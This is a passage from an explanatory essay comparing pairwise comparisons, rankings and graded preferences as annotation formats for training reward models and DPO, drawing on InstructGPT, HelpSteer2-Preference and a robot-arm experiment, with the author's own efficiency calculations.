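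The two questions also produced very different rankings. OpenVoice ranked third of the 18 for being easy to understand and last for recreating the voice. Asking a clear question probably matters more here than a modest difference in efficiency between formats.

### Matching the format to the aim

Asking only for the best response works well for finding one good item, especially when the prompt is long or the best response is likely to stand out. It works less well for scoring, because it gives little information about weaker items. If annotators follow the Plackett-Luce model and responses A, B, C and D have scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, naming the best reveals the order of A and B on 88% of screens, but the order of C and D on only 12%. Estimating the gap between C and D as precisely as the gap between A and B would take about 7.4 times as many screens (own calculation).

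When annotators also name the worst response, the order of C and D is known on 96% of screens (own calculation). A developer who needs to know which responses are bad, such as those that give false explanations, should therefore ask for the worst or use pairs that include weak responses. Under Plackett-Luce, naming only the worst of four responses is worth 3.1 pairs, twice as much as naming only the best. This advantage disappears with normally distributed errors (own calculation), so it would be risky to design a project around it.

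For scoring many short items, asking annotators to pick the best and worst from sets of four or five is a reasonable choice. In larger sets, this format leaves more of the order unknown, even though annotators still have to read every item. If they have already studied nine long responses, asking them to rank the middle seven could add almost as much information as four pairwise comparisons, provided they still rank those carefully.

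## How the choice of format affects a trained reward model

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe training InstructGPT on human rankings. To collect comparisons faster, they asked annotators to rank between four and nine responses per prompt. Annotators first rated each response individually from 1 to 7 and answered questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice, before ranking the responses. The interface encouraged ties between responses of similar quality, and the researchers left tied pairs out of the training data.

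InstructGPT's annotators read and rated every response before ranking them, so the ranking itself probably took little extra time. The ratings may also have made the rankings more consistent. InstructGPT therefore isn't a good guide to how annotators perform when they see nine new responses at once and rank them without rating them.

OpenAI collected rankings for 33,207 training prompts, which imply between 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs before ties are removed (own calculation). The reward model learned from these pairs by splitting. For a ranking of K responses, the loss, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce, was

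loss = −(2 / (K(K − 1))) × Σ log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)).

Here r is the reward model's score, σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model, and the sum runs over all implied pairs. The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the annotator's choices. If the model scores responses A, B, C and D at 3, 2, 1 and 0, the loss is 0.21 for an annotator who ranks them A, B, C, D and 0.37 for one who ranks them B, A, C, D (own calculation).

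People preferred the responses of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This is good evidence that rankings split into pairs can train a useful reward model. It doesn't show that they work better than pairs collected separately, because GPT-3 wasn't trained on human preferences in either format.

### Why shuffling the pairs caused overfitting

When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the implied pairs into one dataset and treated each as a separate training example, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, fitting the training data at the expense of accuracy on new data.

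Their explanation is that the model was trained on each response too often. A response in a ranking of nine belongs to eight pairs, so one pass through the shuffled pairs can update the model eight times on the same text. The model already tended to overfit when trained on the data more than once, and shuffling the pairs had much the same effect. After learning that B beats C, for example, a large model can predict that B beats D by recognising B's wording, without learning what makes B a good explanation.

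The solution was to put all the pairs from one prompt in the same update, so that each response contributed to only one update per pass over the data. Each update used 64 prompts and up to 2,304 pairs. Ouyang and colleagues report that this stopped the overfitting and greatly improved accuracy on held-out data.

It also saved computation, because the model could score each response once and reuse the score in every pair. For nine responses, the model computes 9 scores instead of the 72 it would compute if it processed the 36 pairs separately, with two scores for each pair (own calculation).

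The same rankings caused overfitting when their comparisons were shuffled but not when they were grouped, so the ranking format itself wasn't the cause. An annotator who judged A, B, C and D in six separate pairs would produce data with the same problem. Separate pairs avoid the problem only if each response appears in just one pair.

Shuffling can also make a reward model look more accurate than it is. If a developer shuffles the implied pairs and holds some out for testing, the training pairs may already imply the answers. For example, training pairs that rank A over B and B over C imply that A ranks over C. If one random pair from a ranking of four is held out and the other five are used for training, the training pairs imply the answer half the time. For a ranking of nine, they imply it 78% of the time (own calculation).

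Splitting the data by prompt prevents this. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) split its 4,000 prompts into training, validation and test sets before generating any responses. Ouyang and colleagues split theirs by user, so no user's prompts appeared in both the training and test data.

### Agreement and the accuracy of a reward model

The annotators who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time (±1.5 points). A second group, hired to check the results and not given a screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Researchers in an earlier OpenAI project on summaries had agreed 73% of the time. None of these figures is broken down by the number of responses ranked, so we can't tell whether annotators were less consistent with nine responses than with four.

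Disagreement between annotators limits how accurate a reward model can appear. If two annotators agree on 72.6% of pairs, a model that always predicted the more popular response would match a single annotator between 73% and 84% of the time, depending on how much the pairs vary in difficulty (own calculation).

Ouyang and colleagues divided the annotators into five groups, trained reward models on the judgements of four, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the judgements of the held-out annotators and 72.4% of those of the annotators they were trained on. The second figure could be close to the highest accuracy possible on these judgements or more than ten points below it. A developer comparing formats would need a large test set, preferably with several judgements per pair, because a better format might raise measured accuracy by only a point or two.

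### More responses or more prompts

A developer with a budget for 12,000 responses could collect four responses to each of 3,000 prompts or two responses to each of 6,000. The rankings would imply 18,000 pairs and the second option would give only 6,000, but the errors in pairs from the same prompt are related. If m results have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

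independent results. With an invented correlation of 0.3, the six pairs implied by a ranking of four count as 6 / (1 + 5 × 0.3) = 2.4 independent ones. The 3,000 rankings are then worth 7,200 pairs, which is only 20% more than the 6,000 pairs from different prompts (own calculation).

The earlier figure of 3.6 pairs for a ranking of four responses split into pairs corresponds to a correlation of about 0.13 between those pairs (own calculation). The correlation will be higher if one annotator's taste affects the whole ranking or if the prompt is unusual. People may want a short answer when the prompt asks for an explanation of why the sky is blue for a ten-year-old, but a thorough one when it asks about a tenancy agreement, so six pairs from the sky prompt provide little evidence of how much length matters in general.

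This affects large sets most. At a correlation of 0.3, the 36 pairs implied by a ranking of nine responses count as only 3.1 independent pairs, fewer than the 4.5 separate pairs that nine responses could make. A ranking of K responses is better than separate pairs from different prompts only if the correlation is below 2/(K + 1), which is 0.4 for four responses and 0.2 for nine (own calculation). A single average correlation is a rough summary, though, and it will usually be lower in larger sets because a larger share of their pairs have no response in common.

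This calculation leaves out the time needed to read each prompt. Half of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model were no more than 64 tokens long, so reading a new one would usually take little time. But summarization prompts averaged 424 tokens, compared with 83 for brainstorming. A developer could reasonably use pairs for brainstorming and rankings of four for summaries. The supply of prompts also matters, because a developer with only a few thousand real prompts can still generate as many responses to each as they like.

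The choice of format also affects which of the reward model's errors the chatbot can exploit. Training steers the chatbot towards responses with high scores, and some responses score highly only because the reward model was trained on too few like them. Zhu and colleagues constructed an example with four possible responses in which always choosing the one with the highest estimated score falls short of the best response by at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons people make. To remedy this, they lowered each score according to how uncertain it was. They think InstructGPT's training provided similar protection by penalising the chatbot for moving too far from its starting point.

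Collecting more responses per prompt reduces a reward model's uncertainty about unusual answers to familiar questions, while collecting more prompts reduces its uncertainty about unfamiliar questions. I expect additional prompts to matter more for a general chatbot, because users ask about almost anything. But developers who heavily optimize a chatbot against a reward model may also need widely varied responses.

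### How much weight a long ranking gets

Dividing by the number of implied pairs, as in the InstructGPT formula, gives every ranking the same total weight. A ranking of nine responses then counts no more than a ranking of four, although, as noted earlier, it can contain three times as much information. In a dataset with equal numbers of both and equally good responses, this weighting keeps 75% of the information that the best weights would keep. Adding up the pairs without dividing gives the larger rankings six times the weight of the smaller ones and keeps 94% (own calculation).

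Giving each prompt equal weight is easier to justify if errors within a prompt are strongly correlated. At a correlation of 0.3, a ranking of nine responses provides only 1.3 times as much information as a ranking of four. Equal weights also stop a few prompts with many responses from dominating training. Lambert lists balancing several comparisons per prompt as a separate variant of reward modelling, so developers can't assume that any particular weighting is right.

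### Training on whole rankings

The full-likelihood method uses the negative logarithm of the ranking's Plackett-Luce probability as the loss. If the model gives responses A, B, C and D scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the loss is 1.16 for the ranking A, B, C, D and 1.92 for B, A, C, D (own calculation). The model still scores each response once, so the computation is about the same as for pairs grouped by prompt. According to Lambert, the developers of Starling, an open chatbot, used this loss for its reward model.

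A ranking can also train the chatbot without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this by treating the change in the chatbot's own behaviour as the score. If π(y) is the probability that the chatbot in training gives response y to a prompt, and π₀(y) is the probability that the original version gives it, the score is

s(y) = β log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + β log Z.

The number β controls how strongly training holds the chatbot to its original behaviour. Z is the same for every response to the prompt, and only differences between scores matter, so Z cancels. The weight w(y) in the Plackett-Luce formula is then (π(y) / π₀(y)) raised to the power β.

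Suppose β is 1, and training has made the chatbot twice as likely to write A, no more or less likely to write B, half as likely to write C and a quarter as likely to write D. The weights are 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and the probability of the ranking A, B, C, D is

2/3.75 × 1/1.75 × 0.5/0.75 = 0.20.

Before training, all four weights were 1 and the probability was 1/24, or about 0.04 (own calculation). Training raises this probability by making the chatbot more likely to write highly ranked responses and less likely to write poorly ranked ones. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) derives a similar ranking loss for SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't need the original version of the chatbot.

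Careless rankings of the weaker responses may do more direct harm in DPO than in a reward model. The Plackett-Luce loss gives the most weight to the bottom of a ranking, so if an annotator ordered the two weakest responses at random, DPO would most strongly discourage whichever came last.

Developers can reduce this risk by including a response that is likely to be clearly worse. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* generates five responses per prompt from a deliberately uneven mix of models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Annotators should find it easy to rank a poor response from the smallest model last. However, such easy comparisons provide less information.

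### Splitting against whole rankings in practice

Zhu and colleagues' efficiency theorem and simulation show a modest advantage for training on whole rankings over splitting them into pairs, but results in practice are mixed. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* cites Lee, Yi and Oh, who found that splitting took less computation and performed better than the Plackett-Luce loss on the same rankings. It also cites Xu and Kankanhalli, who proved that the Plackett-Luce model is more robust than the pairwise model. They found that both become fragile when preferences are almost certain, because small changes in some comparisons can then cause large changes in others.

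*Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, from August 2026, also tested the two losses directly. A simulated robot arm learned to open a drawer, close a door and press a button. GPT-5.6 Luna, a model that can interpret images, judged the arm's progress from pictures, either comparing two or ranking three, four or five at a time. The researchers trained one reward model on the rankings with the Plackett-Luce loss and another on the pairs those rankings implied.

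The model answered four questions in each of 182 rounds, or 728 in total. RL-VLM-F, another pairwise method, used one call to have the model analyse each pair and a second to get its choice, which doubled the number of calls to 1,456. The table shows how often the robot succeeded after training, averaged over five runs. The last column is the average of the three tasks (own calculation).

| Method | Drawer | Door | Button | Average |
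|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings of 3, Plackett-Luce | 74% | 40% | 22% | 45% |
| Rankings of 3, splitting | 83% | 44% | 36% | 54% |
| Rankings of 4, Plackett-Luce | 86% | 48% | 41% | 58% |
| Rankings of 4, splitting | 84% | 52% | 45% | 60% |
| Rankings of 5, Plackett-Luce | 81% | 54% | 26% | 54% |
| Rankings of 5, splitting | 89% | 47% | 7% | 48% |
| Pairs, one call each | 89% | 39% | 38% | 55% |
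| Pairs, two calls each | 92% | 39% | 28% | 53% |

Neither loss was consistently better. Only one of the nine comparisons had a p-value below 0.05 (26% against 7% on the button task, p = 0.045), and that p-value rose to 0.405 after correction for the number of comparisons. The researchers nevertheless present this result as evidence that keeping the whole ranking can help. I think the result is too weak to support that, because nine independent tests have a 37% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05 when there is no real difference (own calculation). The experiment could also have missed a large difference, since the standard errors were as high as 22 points.

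The small difference between rankings and pairs is more surprising. With rankings of five, the reward model learned from 20 pictures per round instead of eight. If the model's judgements followed Plackett-Luce with equal accuracy at every set size, 728 rankings of five would be about as informative as 4,000 pairs (own calculation). In practice, they led to no clear improvement over 728 actual pairs.

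The door and button tasks left room for improvement, since an oracle version, which presumably used the simulator's true reward, succeeded 100% and 88% of the time. Perhaps the model judged larger sets less accurately, or repeated the same mistakes, in which case more comparisons would not help. On the drawer task, the oracle succeeded only 86% of the time, so better judgements could hardly have shown an effect there.

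The researchers also tried asking for only one ranking of three per round on the drawer task. This took 182 calls and gave success rates of 49% with Plackett-Luce and 55% with splitting, compared with 89% for 728 pairs. Even in theory, 182 rankings of three are equivalent to only about 425 pairs. Success rates in individual runs ranged from 0% to 85% with Plackett-Luce and from 0% to 100% with splitting, so one ranking per round was not a reliable substitute for four pairs.

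These results concern the value of rankings as training data. Because a model made all the judgements, the results don't show whether people become less consistent as sets grow. A model doesn't get tired, and the cost of having it rank five pictures is quite different from the cost of paying a person to do it.

### Pairs with a strength of preference

Developers can also get more information from two responses by asking how much better one is. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) describes an Nvidia dataset in which annotators rated two responses separately and then said whether one was slightly better, better or much better than the other. They could reject both responses as invalid but couldn't call a tie, because the researchers wanted them to commit to a choice and look for small differences.

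Earlier projects, including Meta's open model Llama 2, had collected preferences in pairs. Meta had also introduced a loss that uses the strength of a preference. *Llama 2* (2023) also used pairs to test the finished chatbot, comparing one response from Llama 2 with one from a rival across more than 4,000 prompts.

For HelpSteer2-Preference, three to five people judged most pairs. Their raw agreement was moderate (weighted kappa 0.489). This version of kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones, so it can't be compared directly with InstructGPT's 72.6%. The researchers then kept the three most similar judgements for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs on which even those differed by more than two points, which raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping the 22% with no clear winner raised it to 0.878.

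Most of the increase follows automatically from removing disagreements, although Wang and colleagues interpret the final figure as a sign of reliable data. If three people chose among the six answers at random, kappa would be 0.83 for the pairs kept under the two-point rule, and 0.86 after removing those with no clear winner (own calculation). But the two-point rule would keep only 28% of those random pairs, compared with about 90% here, so the annotators clearly weren't guessing. The raw figure of 0.489 is a better measure of how consistently people used the format.

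Using the strength of preference seems to have helped the reward model. Wang and colleagues trained several versions on the same 6,766 pairs and tested them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model must tell a good response from a worse one. The ordinary Bradley-Terry loss scored 91.5, as did Meta's version of the loss. Multiplying the loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference raised the score to 92.7, and starting from a model already trained on the separate ratings raised it further to 93.7. Differences of about one point could be partly chance, but the results suggest that the choice of loss matters as well as the annotators' answers.

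Wang and colleagues compared ratings with preferences by collecting both on the same prompts and responses, each in the format the reward model would use. A fair test of pairs against rankings would need the same controls, plus equal annotation time for each format. The judgements used to test the models should come from both formats, since a benchmark made only of pairs might favour a model trained on pairs.

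Asking annotators how strongly they prefer a response also reduces the advantage of rankings over pairs. If two responses are equally good and annotators use all six answers equally often, one graded answer gives up to 1.3 times as much information as an ordinary pair under the logistic model. Four responses shown as two graded pairs then give as much information as up to 2.6 ordinary pairs, and the scale parameter at which a ranking of four loses its advantage rises from 0.72 to 0.82 (own calculation). This assumes that "slightly better" means the same thing from one prompt to the next, and that the training loss makes full use of the graded answer.
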